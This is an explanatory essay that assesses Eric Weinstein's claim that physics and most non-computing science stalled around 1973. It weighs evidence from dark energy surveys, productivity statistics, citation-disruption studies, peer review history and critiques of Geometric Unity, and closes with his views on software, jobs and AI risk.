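# Eric Weinstein's scientific stagnation thesis and where AI fits in it

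## What does Eric Weinstein say has stalled, and how far do the data agree?

Eric Weinstein is a mathematician by training, a former managing director of Thiel Capital (the investment firm of the technology investor Peter Thiel) and the host of The Portal, a podcast that began in 2019. He works on physics outside the universities and has proposed a unified theory called Geometric Unity. He is known largely for arguing that fundamental physics, and much of science and technology outside computing, have made little basic progress since about the early 1970s. He blames institutions that depend on growth and a scattered habit of suppressing awkward ideas. There is better evidence on whether progress has stalled than on who is to blame.

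Weinstein's stagnation thesis combines three claims, each of which could be wrong on its own. He says that the basic equations of physics have not changed since the Standard Model, the theory of particles and forces that physicists completed in the 1970s. He also says that technological progress outside computing has slowed so much that ordinary life looks much as it did fifty years ago. Finally, he says that the economy is in trouble because its growth depended on scientific discovery, which has stalled.

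### The claim and its dates

Physicists describe nature with two theories that do not fit together. General relativity, which Albert Einstein finished in 1915, treats gravity as the bending of space and time by matter. The Standard Model covers the known particles and every force except gravity: electromagnetism, the weak force behind some kinds of radioactive decay, and the strong force that binds quarks into protons and neutrons. Theorists had written down essentially all of it by the mid-1970s, and experimenters found the remaining particles over the following decades, including the top quark in 1995.

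String theory is the leading attempt to describe gravity and the other forces in one theory. It replaces point particles with tiny vibrating strings, whose different vibrations would look to us like different particles, including the one that carries gravity. The mathematics requires extra dimensions of space. No experiment has yet confirmed a prediction specific to string theory, but it has dominated fundamental theory since the mid-1980s. In IAI's 2023 interview *Eric Weinstein*, Weinstein defends string theory against some of its critics but blames the culture around it for the state of the field. He thinks physicists should understand their two existing theories properly before trying to merge them.

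Weinstein discussed the wider claim at length in 2019 with Thiel, the first guest on The Portal. Weinstein proposed a thought experiment, the screens test, in which you remove all the screens from a room and ask, "How do you know you're not in 1973 but for issues of design?" Thiel answered with productivity statistics and the worsening fortunes of younger generations. He also contrasted bits with atoms, saying that progress had continued in computing and software but slowed in physical technology.

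The test is vivid but somewhat biased toward finding stagnation. It removes screens, the main product of the period, and it looks in a living room, where vaccines, solar farms and gene sequencing are unlikely to appear. It does capture some slowdown in how homes have changed, however. A visitor carried from 1923 to 1973 would have noticed the refrigerator, the air conditioner and the plastics, even without the television.

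Weinstein's other example came from physics. Experimenters found quarks in 1968, which changed the picture of protons and neutrons but had no apparent consequences for industry, whereas earlier physics had led to nuclear power and the semiconductor. Weinstein wondered whether we had picked one orchard clean and not yet reached the next. Thiel replied that quarks make no difference to chemistry, which is what counts on a human scale, and added that even the fundamental discoveries had probably stopped after the mid-1970s. The quark example is slightly awkward for the thesis because physicists made the discovery before the supposed stall, and its lack of practical use is evidence about technology that tells us little about the health of physics.

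Weinstein's starting date depends on what he is describing. He dates the economic change precisely, to 1971–73 in some accounts and 1972–74 in his conversation with Thiel, who put it somewhere between 1968 and 1973. Weinstein's broadest range is 1965 to 1975. He uses 1984 for a narrower change, the rise of string theory. That year, Michael Green and John Schwarz showed that an inconsistency that threatened the theory cancels out, and large numbers of theorists began working on it.

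These dates are hard to fit into one causal story. String theory cannot have started a stall that began ten years earlier, though it may have prolonged it. A lack of physics discoveries after 1973 also cannot explain why the economy faltered that year, since discoveries usually take decades to reach industry. The quark example suggests a version that fits the dates better, in which *useful* physics ran out before fundamental physics did. By 2026 Weinstein was conceding that the question is which science has stalled, and that is much easier to test.

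### Physics since the 1970s

The obvious counterexamples are the Higgs boson, gravitational waves, neutrino mass and the accelerating expansion of the universe, but they do not all count the same way. Physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, found the Higgs boson in 2012, and the LIGO detectors in the United States picked up gravitational waves in 2015. Both were major experimental achievements that confirmed existing equations. Theorists had predicted the Higgs boson in 1964, and Einstein had predicted gravitational waves in 1916.

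The discovery that neutrinos have mass did change the theory. In the Standard Model of the 1970s, these light, hard-to-detect particles had no mass. In 1998 physicists at the Super-Kamiokande detector in Japan found that neutrinos switch from one type to another as they travel, which they can only do if they have mass. The equations therefore need extra terms, but physicists still do not know which ones.

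The accelerating expansion of the universe is a mixed case. Two teams studying exploding stars reported in 1998 that the expansion is speeding up, when astronomers had expected gravity to be slowing it down. The team leaders won the 2011 Nobel Prize, and the standard account now attributes 68.3 per cent of the universe's contents to "dark energy" (Schilling, 2026, *Dark energy could be fading*). Yet in its simplest form, dark energy is a new value for the cosmological constant, a term that Einstein added to the equations of general relativity in 1917 and later dropped.

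They also accepted it quickly. In Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026), the cosmologist Joshua Frieman remembers planning a workshop in 1997 on the possibility of a "missing energy", then a niche idea. He says only a few dozen people signed up at first, but everyone wanted to come after the announcement in early 1998.

Weinstein is therefore nearly right that the equations haven't changed. Neutrino mass is an exception, though a fairly modest one. But this is a much narrower claim than saying nothing has been discovered, which would be false. In 1998, for example, astronomers found that the expansion of the universe is accelerating, which changed their account of what the universe contains.

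### Dark energy and DESI

Dark energy is also where the equations are most likely to change next, and Weinstein expects results from DESI, the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument, to contradict general relativity. DESI is mounted on a telescope in Arizona and maps the positions and distances of galaxies. Sound waves in the early universe left galaxies slightly more likely to lie a certain distance apart, and researchers use that distance as a ruler to measure how fast the universe was expanding at different times.

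Cosmologists describe dark energy by a number *w*, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density. For a cosmological constant, *w* is always −1. To look for change they let it vary:

w(a) = w₀ + wₐ(1 − a)

Here *a* is the size of the universe relative to today, w₀ is the present value of *w*, and wₐ measures how *w* changes. If dark energy is constant, w₀ = −1 and wₐ = 0. *Constraints on Dynamical Dark Energy from Multiple Probes* (Abbott, Adamow and colleagues, 2026) combines six years of observations by the Dark Energy Survey, a separate project in Chile, with DESI's measurements and the cosmic microwave background, the afterglow of the Big Bang. It reports w₀ = −0.82 and wₐ = −0.63. On those numbers, *w* was about −1.1 when the universe was half its present size and has since risen past −1, which would mean dark energy is weakening.

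Abbott and colleagues report a result 3.0 sigma from a constant, a gap that chance alone would produce about once in 370 tries. Particle physicists usually require 5 sigma, or odds of less than one in a million, before they claim a discovery. When the team left out one kind of data at a time, the figure ranged from 2.3 to 3.2 sigma. They describe the overall result as a "weak preference".

*Cosmological constraints from the DESI DR1 Bispectrum Full-Shape and DR2 BAO* (2026) reports that DESI data alone show no significant preference for dark energy that changes over time. Adding cosmic microwave background data raises the preference to 2.8 sigma. The comparable figure from DESI's own 2025 analysis was 3.1 sigma, according to *Breaking Free from the Swampland of Impossible Universes through the DESI Portal* (2026).

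Supernovae, the exploding stars behind the 1998 discovery, once made the case for changing dark energy look stronger. The Dark Energy Survey has since recalibrated its sample, and *Study of dynamical dark energy* (Wang, Wang and Zhang, 2026) notes that the evidence then fell to 3.2 sigma. The paper's own results range from 2.1 to 3.7 sigma, depending on the sample and the formula for *w*. *Supernovae Unite* (Tucker, 2026) uses 2,884 supernovae and finds 2.5 or 3.1 sigma, depending on the statistical method. A Bayesian comparison, which penalizes the more flexible theory for its extra freedom, favors changing dark energy only weakly.

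Experts disagree about how to interpret this evidence. Catherine Heymans, the Astronomer Royal for Scotland, told Schilling that she was "very convinced". The Cambridge cosmologist George Efstathiou cited the team's claim that the chance of a fluke was 1 in 50,000, and said he was even more confident that their interpretation is wrong. More data will help, and Berkeley Lab (2026), which manages DESI, expects the first dark energy results from the full five years of data in 2027. DESI finished its planned survey in April 2026 with more than 47 million galaxies and quasars, compared with the 34 million its designers had hoped for.

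Even a firm result would not break general relativity by itself, because a slowly changing field is compatible with Einstein's equations. The simplest fields of that kind cannot explain the crossing of −1, however. Abbott and colleagues mention dark energy that interacts with dark matter, or a modified theory of gravity, as possible explanations. Weinstein needs a change to gravity, but in the direct test so far, reported by Berkeley Lab in November 2024, the clustering of galaxies over 11 billion years matched general relativity. His prediction is still open. If it comes true, the evidence will have come from a publicly funded collaboration of more than 900 researchers, which would weaken the claim that institutions bury disruptive findings.

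### Science at large

Outside physics there is no short list of equations to compare, so economists count inputs and outputs. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, treat growth as the product of two things:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

Computer chips are their clearest example. The number of transistors that fit on a given area of chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, a pattern called Moore's law. This is steady growth of about 41 per cent a year, and maintaining it now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If growth has stayed the same while the number of researchers has risen 18-fold, research productivity must have fallen to an eighteenth of its old level. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) gives the decline as about 6.8 per cent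 a year, which compounds to a factor of 18 in a little over forty years.

Chips are an odd example to use in support of Weinstein, since they belong to the one area he exempts. Chip progress never stalled, but firms spent more and more to keep it going. Bloom and colleagues find the same pattern across a broad range of case studies, and they attribute exponential growth in general to rising research effort that offsets falling research productivity. This pattern amounts to stagnation only where the effort stops rising.

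Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* also raises a fair objection to the economists' measure when it questions why constant exponential growth should be treated as normal. After 25 doublings, chips were some 32 million times as dense as in the early 1970s, and the next doubling adds as much density as all the earlier ones combined. Measured by the density added per researcher, productivity has risen more than a million-fold. The economists' measure still seems right for living standards, which people compare in percentages, but it is less obviously right for deciding whether scientists have become worse at science.

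Park and colleagues, writing in *Nature* in 2023, used citations to measure how disruptive 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents were. Their measure, the CD index, gives a score to each later work that cites a paper or anything in its reference list. A later work scores +1 if it cites the paper but none of its references, on the idea that the paper has displaced the work it built on. It scores −1 if it cites both and 0 if it cites only the references. The index is the average of these scores, and it fell over the decades for both papers and patents. The absolute number of highly disruptive works held steady, however. For Weinstein's thesis, this matters because a constant supply of breakthroughs from a much larger body of research resembles the chip story and is well short of a halt.

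The index can score a paper too high if the database is missing the paper's reference list. Suppose ten later papers count towards a score. Six cite only the original, three cite both it and its references, and one cites only the references. The score is (6 − 3)/10, or 0.3. If the original's reference list is missing, all nine papers that cite it count as +1, the tenth drops out, and the score rises to 1, the maximum. Holst and colleagues argue in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024) that this error explains most of the decline Park's team measured. Older records lack references more often, so the average score fell as record-keeping improved. When Holst's team excludes works with no recorded references, the decline disappears for papers and shrinks for patents.

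Park and colleagues replied in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025). Using the critics' own data, metric and regression, they still find a significant decline, as large as the gap between an average paper and a Nobel winner's. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), an inventory of this literature, lists a study by Petersen and colleagues of 7.8 million papers from 1995 to 2015 in which the trend, after controls, is "at the level of noise". Its objections are that the steepest fall came before 1995 and that the study leaves out papers with fewer than ten references. Both are reasonable, but the first also weakens the case for a decline, because the decades before 1995 have the worst records. Until someone settles whether poor records explain the early fall, citation data are weak support for a general stagnation.

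The best support for Weinstein's dates comes from the economy, where productivity growth slowed when he says it did. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, output per hour of work in American business grew by roughly 2.8 per cent a year from the late 1940s to 1973, and by about 1.5 per cent a year from 1973 to the mid-1990s. Output per hour doubles in 25 years at the earlier rate and in 47 years at the later one.

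Economists have long argued over what caused the slowdown, which began around the time of the oil embargo of October 1973. Growth recovered to nearly 3 per cent for about a decade from 1995, driven by computing and without any new fundamental physics, then fell back to about 1.5 per cent in the years up to 2019. Total factor productivity, which measures how much more an economy produces from the same inputs, seems to have been growing more and more slowly since the 1920s, according to Works in Progress' *Scientific slowdown is not inevitable* (2022). If so, 1973 marks a bad period within a much longer slowdown.

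### Why research might slow down

The simplest explanation is that the easy discoveries have already been made. This is a strong candidate for fundamental physics, because the energies at which gravity and quantum theory should visibly conflict are about a million billion times higher than the largest particle collider can reach. Without experiments to correct them, theorists might well make little progress however open-minded their institutions were. The explanation is weaker for science as a whole. Works in Progress points out that one field can run out of new ideas while research in general does not, much as progressive rock faded and other kinds of music took its place. Case studies that follow one product for forty years will tend to include the period when it becomes harder to improve.

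The economist Benjamin Jones developed a related explanation, the burden of knowledge. Each generation has more to learn before it reaches the frontier, so researchers start later, specialise more narrowly and need larger teams. Thiel argued in 2019 that specialisation leaves nobody able to judge whether a whole field is making progress, and that this makes exaggeration easier.

Jay Bhattacharya, then a professor at Stanford, and the economist Mikko Packalen blame incentives. In UnHerd (2023), they describe an idea's life as exploration, then breakthroughs, then a long phase of incremental work. Most new ideas fail, and the good ones look much like the bad ones at first. Universities now judge scientists by how often others cite them, and citations are plentiful only where many people already work, so joining a crowded topic is better for a scientist's career than exploring. Leading journals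 repeatedly rejected key early papers on the technology behind mRNA vaccines. Bhattacharya and Packalen also distrust the claim that discoveries have run out, since physicists were saying much the same in the late nineteenth century, shortly before relativity. But citation counting spread gradually over several decades, which fits a slow decline much better than a sudden break in 1973.

In 2019, Weinstein was less committed on these questions than his later reputation suggests. He asked Thiel whether the change of the early 1970s might be a scientific problem rather than a man-made one. Thiel called the two possibilities nature and culture, and said he went back and forth between them. They agreed that each could be mistaken for the other, because a field that has run out of discoveries will develop bad institutions, and bad institutions will make a field look exhausted even when it isn't.

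## How are growth obligations and idea suppression supposed to hold science back?

Weinstein uses two ideas to explain how institutions go bad. Embedded Growth Obligations, or EGOs, are commitments that an institution makes in good times and can keep only if growth continues. The Distributed Idea Suppression Complex, or DISC, is his name for the many separate practices that he says protect such institutions from people who point out the problem. The claim about growth is easier to check because anyone can count professors and posts, while outsiders have trouble telling a suppressed idea from a bad one.

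### Promises that need growth

Weinstein first described EGOs publicly in January 2017, according to The Portal Wiki's *Embedded Growth Obligations*. He starts with the period from 1945 to about 1970, when American growth was fast, steady and widely shared, and institutions planned as if it would last. Law firms hired associates who expected to become partners and hire associates of their own, and professors trained students to become professors. When growth slowed, leaders could either promise less or pretend that nothing had changed.

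Weinstein thinks most institutions with growth obligations pretended they were still meeting them, then promoted people who would go along with it. In March 2020 he wrote that the current leaders had risen because they could avoid upsetting their own and other institutions while those institutions lied about their success. An honest critic threatens such an institution because newcomers might stop joining if they knew their real prospects.

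On 2 January 2021, Weinstein reduced the theory to three lines. Every institution has an EGO, "every institution that can't meet its EGO becomes pathological", and growth fell. The step from unmet promises to pathology is doubtful, because an institution can shrink instead. Thiel made this point in their 2019 conversation, suggesting that universities could admit fewer doctoral students and law firms could pay partners less. Weinstein replied that a dishonest university could use its prestige to outcompete an honest one. His answer is reasonable as long as applicants can't see the odds for themselves.

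Weinstein credits the idea to Derek de Solla Price, a physicist turned historian of science. In *Science Since Babylon* (1961), Price showed that science had been doubling in size roughly every 15 years and argued that this had to end. Weinstein builds on this argument when he claims that the economy stalled because science did. Price predicted only that growth would level off, and Weinstein added the claim that institutions would lie about it.

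### The professor arithmetic

Weinstein says the research university has the steepest EGO of any major sector, and some invented numbers show why. Suppose each professor trains ten would-be professors over a 30-year career. All ten can find posts only if the number of posts grows tenfold in that time:

(1 + g)³⁰ = 10, so g ≈ 0.08

That is growth of about 8 per cent a year, or a doubling every nine years. If the number of posts stays the same, only one student in ten gets a post, when the professor retires. Even at Price's rate, posts would only quadruple in 30 years, so six of the ten students would not get one.

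The real figures are not far off. Richard Larson and colleagues estimated in 2014 that an American engineering professor trains 7.8 PhDs over a career. If that career lasts 30 years, the number of professorships would have to grow by about 7 per cent a year to give them all one. Without growth, about one in eight would get one. But many engineers want jobs in industry, so most of those who miss out may not have been counting on a professorship.

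Physics ran into this problem at about the time Weinstein says it did. According to the historian David Kaiser, 1,053 applicants competed for 53 jobs through the American Institute of Physics placement service in 1971. This is good evidence that universities had expanded on the assumption of continued growth. But students saw that the jobs had gone, and the number of new American physics PhDs fell by roughly 40 per cent over the following decade, which fits the theory less well. Weinstein argues that universities have since come to rely on foreign researchers and cheap student labour, which would have let them put off a lasting correction.

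He also gives particle physics as an example, writing in February 2019 that its researchers are honest about their experiments but "fib" about their prospects because the field needs growth. People who need an ever larger collider could plausibly oversell the next one. However, he was commenting on a public argument that the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder had started by criticising such promises on her blog, so the dissent was easy to find in this case.

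### Where the DISC is supposed to operate

The Portal Wiki's *The Distributed Idea Suppression Complex (The DISC)* traces the term to episode 15 of the podcast. Weinstein defined it at length in episode 18, on 15 January 2020. In The Portal Wiki's *Slipping the DISC*, he describes the DISC as a large collection of structures, many of which emerged separately, and says "it's not controlled in any one place". A practice belongs to the DISC if it protects institutions from individuals making "valid and reasonable points". His examples range from journal refereeing to press silence about a presidential candidate. An idea can be suppressed without being completely hidden, as long as nobody acts on it.

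In episode 19, Weinstein says that in science the DISC "lives" in closed committees, refereeing and the panels that award grants. A paper goes to an anonymous expert, who may be a competitor and can delay it, demand changes or recommend rejection. Other scientists may never find out what they missed. He compares this to an autoimmune disease, in which the body's defences attack healthy tissue.

Decent evidence supports parts of this. In a 2022 experiment, Jürgen Huber and colleagues sent the same finance paper to several hundred reviewers under different names. When they named only a Nobel laureate as author, 23 per cent recommended rejection, compared with 65 per cent when they named only a little-known junior colleague. That is a large bias towards famous authors, though it does not show that referees single out disruptive ideas.

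Pierre Azoulay and colleagues came closer to testing that in 2019. They studied fields in the life sciences in which a leading researcher had died early, and found that outsiders then published about 8 per cent more papers there, including a disproportionate number that became highly cited. It looks as if the leading researchers had been holding back new ideas, although few of them had controlled journals or grant panels. Outsiders mostly seem to have stayed away by choice, which suggests that Weinstein is right about the deterrent but may be wrong about its source.

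### The mice

Weinstein's most detailed example is his brother Bret's work on laboratory mice. Bret, an evolutionary biologist, began the work in the late 1990s as a graduate student at the University of Michigan. The Portal released an episode about it on 18 January 2020, advertised with the line "All of our Mice are Broken" (*Bret Weinstein*, 2020).

Telomeres are stretches of repeated DNA at the ends of chromosomes. They shorten each time a cell divides, and a human cell eventually stops dividing. Bret Weinstein saw this limit as a compromise, because it stops runaway cells from becoming tumours but also prevents old tissue from repairing itself indefinitely. Laboratory mice did not seem to fit, because they had short lives even though their telomeres were about ten times as long as ours.

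He suspected the breeding colonies were responsible. Many laboratories bought their mice from the Jackson Laboratory in Maine, where, he says, the staff stopped breeding from animals older than eight months. Protection against tumours gives little reproductive advantage to mice that breed only before cancer is likely, so mice with long telomeres and vigorous tissue would take over the colony. Such mice would heal unusually well and get cancer unusually often, and he worried that they would therefore make toxic drugs look safe.

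Bret Weinstein says he suggested the idea by telephone to a telomere researcher, whose laboratory tested it. *Wild-derived inbred mouse strains have short telomeres* (2000) reports that telomeres were considerably shorter in strains recently derived from wild mice than in established laboratory strains. It also reports no correlation between telomere length and lifespan. This doesn't refute him, since the effects of slower tissue ageing and more cancer on lifespan could cancel out.

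Bret Weinstein's own paper, written with Deborah Ciszek, had more trouble. In The Portal Wiki's *Bret Weinstein*, he recalls that *Nature* rejected it without sending it to referees. At *Experimental Gerontology*, a referee criticised it at great length. He told the editors that the criticisms were poor and offered to answer any they thought important. As he remembers it, they accepted the paper within about an hour. It was published in 2002 under a title beginning "The reserve-capacity hypothesis". The brothers also complain about how others shared the credit, but their memories alone are not enough to settle that.

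So journals published both the measurement and the theory within a few years, and in one case the editors overruled a hostile referee to do it. The remaining complaint is that nobody acted on the warning about drugs. Bret Weinstein says reporters were keen until they consulted experts, and that a later official report on drug safety did not mention mice. This could have happened because the experts were protecting themselves, or because they thought he was wrong.

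The supplier, the Jackson Laboratory, eventually responded to the general claim. Its article *Telomere length in mice* (2020) says that inbreeding and domestication do not significantly affect telomere length. It also says that some wild-derived mice have longer telomeres on average than C57BL/6J, one of the original laboratory strains, while others have shorter ones. The article gives no data, and the laboratory sells the mice, so this does not settle the question. Researchers studying a different species, the white-footed mouse, found longer telomeres in three inbred lines than in the outbred stock they came from. That supports the idea that captivity can change telomeres, but it does not show that early retirement from breeding is the reason. Bret Weinstein said in 2020 that nobody had tested that explanation directly.

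The claim about drugs is much weaker. Before companies try a drug on people, regulators normally want toxicity tests in a rodent, often a rat, and in a second kind of animal, such as a dog. One of his examples is Vioxx, a painkiller that its maker withdrew in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks. The usual explanation is that the drug upsets the balance of substances that control blood clotting, which has little to do with how well a mouse repairs its tissues. Bret Weinstein probably deserved a better hearing than he got, but the brothers have not shown that anyone suppressed a discovery about dangerous medicines.

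### Peer review and the Mansfield Amendment

Weinstein calls refereeing "peer injunction" and says it is a recent import from biomedicine. He has also linked it to the 1965 Medicare law and to a 1975 dispute over the National Science Foundation, the US agency that funds much basic research. Historians would partly agree. The Royal Society in London was already commissioning written reports on papers in the 1830s, but many journals refereed only occasionally until well into the twentieth century. As Weinstein says, *Nature* published Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on DNA without refereeing it. It made refereeing routine only in 1973.

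Einstein would have sympathised with Weinstein's objection to peer review. In 1936 he withdrew a paper from *Physical Review* because the editor had shown it to a referee. The paper argued that gravitational waves do not exist, but the referee had found the mistake in its argument, and Einstein changed his conclusion before publishing elsewhere.

The connection with Medicare is loose. The 1965 law required hospitals to have committees review patients' care, and doctors came to call this sort of check on one another "peer review". The law did not create refereeing at journals, and outside scientists had been judging grant applications for the National Institutes of Health since the 1940s.

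Weinstein's claim about 1975 is better supported. Members of Congress were attacking grants they thought wasteful or offensive, and the House voted to give Congress a veto over individual awards, though this never became law. The historian Melinda Baldwin argues that scientists responded by presenting peer review as what made their work trustworthy, and that its prestige grew as a result. On this account, they were protecting science from politicians, which is a different origin from the one the DISC would suggest, although peer review could still have been abused later.

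Refereeing is also a poor explanation for a stall in fundamental physics. Since 1991 physicists have routinely posted papers to an open online archive before any referee sees them. Moderators screen submissions and newcomers may need an endorsement, but posting there is still much easier than publishing in a journal. If referees had been blocking the next theory, physics should have recovered sooner than fields that had no such archive.

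Weinstein also blames the Mansfield Amendment of 1969, which barred the Defense Department from funding research without a direct and apparent relationship to a military function. The timing fits the crash in physics jobs, and the amendment did discourage the military from supporting open-ended work. But Congress softened the wording a year later, and the department found that only a small share of its university projects failed the test. The cost of the Vietnam War was also already putting pressure on federal support for physics, so the amendment looks like one of several causes of the crash. It also had nothing to do with suppressing ideas, since Congress only changed what the military could pay for.

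### Geometric Unity and its critics

Weinstein cites his own theory of physics, Geometric Unity, as another example. It starts with four-dimensional space-time and adds all the possible ways of measuring distances at each point. Specifying one of these ways takes ten numbers, so the larger space has 14 dimensions. Weinstein hopes to derive gravity and the known particles from the geometry of that space. He presented the idea at Oxford in 2013 and released a paper in April 2021.

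Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician who worked on related problems before moving to AI research at Google, published a critique of Weinstein's theory in February 2021 with a physicist using the pseudonym Theo Polya. They based it on the Oxford lecture. One objection is that the theory's equations need a mathematical operation, which Weinstein calls the "Shiab operator", that does not exist in the required form unless he uses complex numbers in a way that causes new physical problems. Another is that the quantum version of the theory has an anomaly, the kind of inconsistency that once threatened string theory.

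Weinstein has refused to answer the critique because one of its authors, Polya, is anonymous. This is a weak reason, since a mathematical objection is right or wrong whoever makes it. It is also an odd reason for Weinstein to give, because Polya wanted anonymity for career reasons and Weinstein himself has told young scientists that senior people can wreck their careers.

Robert Wright makes a broader version of this point in Nonzero's *Is Eric Weinstein a crackpot?* (2021). Popular podcasts have given Weinstein hours to describe Geometric Unity but have mostly not invited Nguyen. Wright argues that if a DISC includes everyone who makes unwelcome ideas harder to hear, Weinstein has become part of one.

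Wright also thinks the theory explains too much. He finds several of Weinstein's stories believable but sees no need for a single cause, since professors protect their status, university presidents like cheap graduate students, and economists do not want to relearn their subject. Weinstein's answer, in a 2023 post, is that he is describing a single point of failure and not "a million different problems". To be convincing, he would need to show that these ordinary vices got worse when growth slowed. Scientists also resisted new ideas before then. Most geologists rejected continental drift for decades and accepted it in the 1960s, near the end of the boom.

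Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University, is a useful critic because he agrees with much of the complaint. He has criticised string theory for years, and in *Epistemic Collapse at the WSJ* (2025) he says that fundamental theory has suffered "a sort of intellectual collapse" as well as a slowdown. But he dismisses Weinstein's talk of UFOs and Jeffrey Epstein as irrelevant, and objects to journalists who use it to discredit serious criticism of physics. In a comment on the post, the physicist Kevin Zhou complains that the critics' picture is decades out of date. He says that about a third of high-energy theorists work on what new experiments might reveal, and that most people don't know these theorists exist. If he is right, string theory dominates the field less than Weinstein suggests.

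### What would count as suppression?

The DISC is hard to test because its definition covers only *valid* ideas. A rejected idea is not an example until someone has shown that it was right, but Weinstein often treats the rejection as part of the evidence.

Suppose scientists propose 1,000 radical ideas, of which 10 are right, and referees reject all 10 along with 980 of the 990 wrong ones. Even though the referees rejected every correct idea, a rejected idea still has only about a 1 per cent chance of being right, the same as before review. Knowing that an idea was rejected therefore barely helps us judge whether it is right, and evidence that good ideas are suppressed has to come from rejected ideas that later proved correct. Weinstein says he has such a case. He recalls proposing what became the Seiberg–Witten equations, an important tool in geometry, in about 1987 and being told they could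 not be right. Nathan Seiberg and Edward Witten published them in 1994. Nguyen, who wrote his doctoral thesis on the equations, doubts the story. Dated notes from the 1980s would help a great deal in checking it.

It is also unclear whether slow growth is supposed to be the cause of bad institutions or the result. In the three-line version, growth falls first and institutions go bad as a result. But in January 2020 Weinstein said the DISC had been holding back some of the best ideas for escaping the country's economic problems, which would make bad institutions a cause of slow growth. Both could be true if an initial slowdown damaged the institutions and they then prolonged it. In that case the DISC cannot explain how the slowdown began, and Weinstein needs another explanation, such as the limits to growth that Price described.

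In 2020 Weinstein stressed that nobody was in charge of the DISC, but by 2026 he was asking whether someone had deliberately steered physics away from productive work, though he said he did not know. The question is not absurd, since governments have kept parts of nuclear physics secret since the 1940s, but it needs different evidence. Bad incentives can produce the DISC without anyone planning it, whereas deliberate steering would require people to give and follow instructions, and would probably leave documents. If Weinstein found such evidence, he would no longer need growth obligations to explain why physics stalled.

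## Where do software and AI fit in Weinstein's account?

Weinstein excludes computing from the stagnation, but since at least 2016 he has argued that software threatens ordinary jobs and the market economy itself. By 2026 he also saw AI as a possible way out of the stall in physics, and he was worried about the possible consequences.

### Computing as the exception

Weinstein seldom says outright that computing is exempt from the stagnation, although his screens test implies it. Thiel made the point more plainly in 2019 by contrasting bits with atoms. Weinstein had used the same contrast in 2016, but to explain why musicians could no longer rely on selling records.

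The test is a poor way to judge AI, which most people use through a screen. But a smart speaker has no screen, and anyone who asked it a question and got a sensible answer would know it wasn't 1973. Weinstein accepts such exceptions. In *Jeffrey Epstein Was A Front! The Collapse Has Already Started!* (2025), an interview with Steven Bartlett on The Diary Of A CEO, he said that a drone bringing him coffee would reveal the year, but that drones were not yet a big part of most people's lives.

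### Jobs as loops

Weinstein set out his early view of software in Edge's *Anthropic Capitalism And The New Gimmick Economy* (2016). "Anthropic" refers to a style of argument in physics, not the AI company. In such arguments, something that looks like a law may only be a feature of the time and place we live in. Weinstein suspected that this was true of market capitalism. Cory Doctorow (2016), in *The Gimmick Economy*, joked that being a managing director of Thiel Capital didn't mean Weinstein thought capitalism had a future.

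The argument about jobs starts from how programs run. Some instructions run once, while others repeat in a loop with small variations. For example, a program might have 1,000 instructions that run once and a loop of ten instructions that runs a million times. The loop accounts for ten million of the 10,001,000 steps, so if the program were paused at a random step, it would almost certainly be in the loop.

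Weinstein thinks most skilled jobs are loops too. A dentist or an accountant trains for years and then does versions of the same thing every day. Earlier machines took over low-value work and pushed people towards better jobs, but software threatens repetitive work at every skill level. That leaves one-off work, such as founding a company or writing a poem, and no school knows how to teach most people to make a living from it. In a talk for Big Think, Weinstein called universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, only "a first draft" of part of an answer. He expected a future system to be both more capitalist and more socialist than any we have now.

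His second argument, about prices, was that markets would fail in more of the economy as files replaced more objects. Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else and nobody can exclude people who don't pay. National defence is the usual example, and governments fund it through taxes because a market would not. A vinyl record is an ordinary private good, but a music file can be copied endlessly. Weinstein argued that central banks and statistical agencies would come under pressure to disguise these market failures, and he called the result the "gimmick economy".

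This second argument no longer holds up well. Copying a file costs little, but companies have become good at shutting out people who don't pay. Sales of recorded music fell for about fifteen years, then recovered as listeners took up paid streaming. The main AI companies keep their best models on their own servers and charge for access, so they can exclude people who don't pay, much as a toll road operator can, whereas an army protects people whether or not they pay.

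The argument about jobs is stronger, but it is hard to reconcile with the stagnation thesis. If software replaces a lot of repetitive work, output per hour should rise quickly. Yet it grew slowly in the years up to 2019, and American unemployment was falling. Weinstein could reply that software had not yet had this effect. He also wrote in 2016 that "We have strong growth without wage increases", although his theory of growth obligations depends on growth having fallen. He might explain this by saying the official growth figures are misleading, but he gives no evidence for that in the essay.

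### Danger without general intelligence

On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2019, Weinstein again said that repetitive work was in the "cross hairs" of software. He added that "repetitive" could cover things that had never happened before, if they were new combinations of familiar parts. This broader definition is useful because it covers what language models, the programs behind today's chatbots, routinely do when they produce new sentences from familiar words and grammar.

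He also told Fridman that people were wrong to wait for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any intellectual task a person can, because a much simpler program could already be dangerous. His example was a program that sends out many versions of a scam letter, records which ones bring in money, copies those with small changes, and drops the others. After enough rounds the letters could become very persuasive, even though the program would contain no explanation of why they worked.

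Weinstein called this "artificial outtelligence" and compared it to an orchid that looks like a female insect. Males that try to mate with the flower spread its pollen. Because they learn to ignore poor imitations, only convincing flowers reproduce, so the insects' intelligence improves the trick that fools them. The comparison is a good one, and advertisers already test versions of a message in much the same way. But the method needs workable variations, and random changes to a letter mostly produce nonsense. Weinstein recognised that the system would have to be expressive enough to keep finding new forms. Language models have since made workable variations much easier to produce.

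Fridman then mentioned that OpenAI was holding back a new text generator because of the risks. Weinstein said he was delighted but that the company would eventually release it, which it did later that year. He said he could make a decent case for researchers discussing the dangers openly and another for keeping quiet. He wanted them to spend more time thinking about what would happen if they succeeded.

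### Language models in 2025

By July 2025 Weinstein described the stagnation partly in the past tense. He told Bartlett that "the era of stasis" was over, although he was talking about wars and the decline of the post-1945 order. On AI, he said that a great deal was happening and that everything had been "really stagnant" before.

His view of work had changed little, but he could now better explain how machines would take it over. A language model learns from a very large amount of text, broken into small units called tokens, by predicting which token comes next. Weinstein pointed out that the same approach works on photographs, music or the amino acids that make up proteins, as long as there are enough examples. He argued that most of what people do all day is repetitive, so it leaves plenty of examples, and AI doesn't need general intelligence to copy it. He thought even his conversation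 with Bartlett had mostly followed a script.

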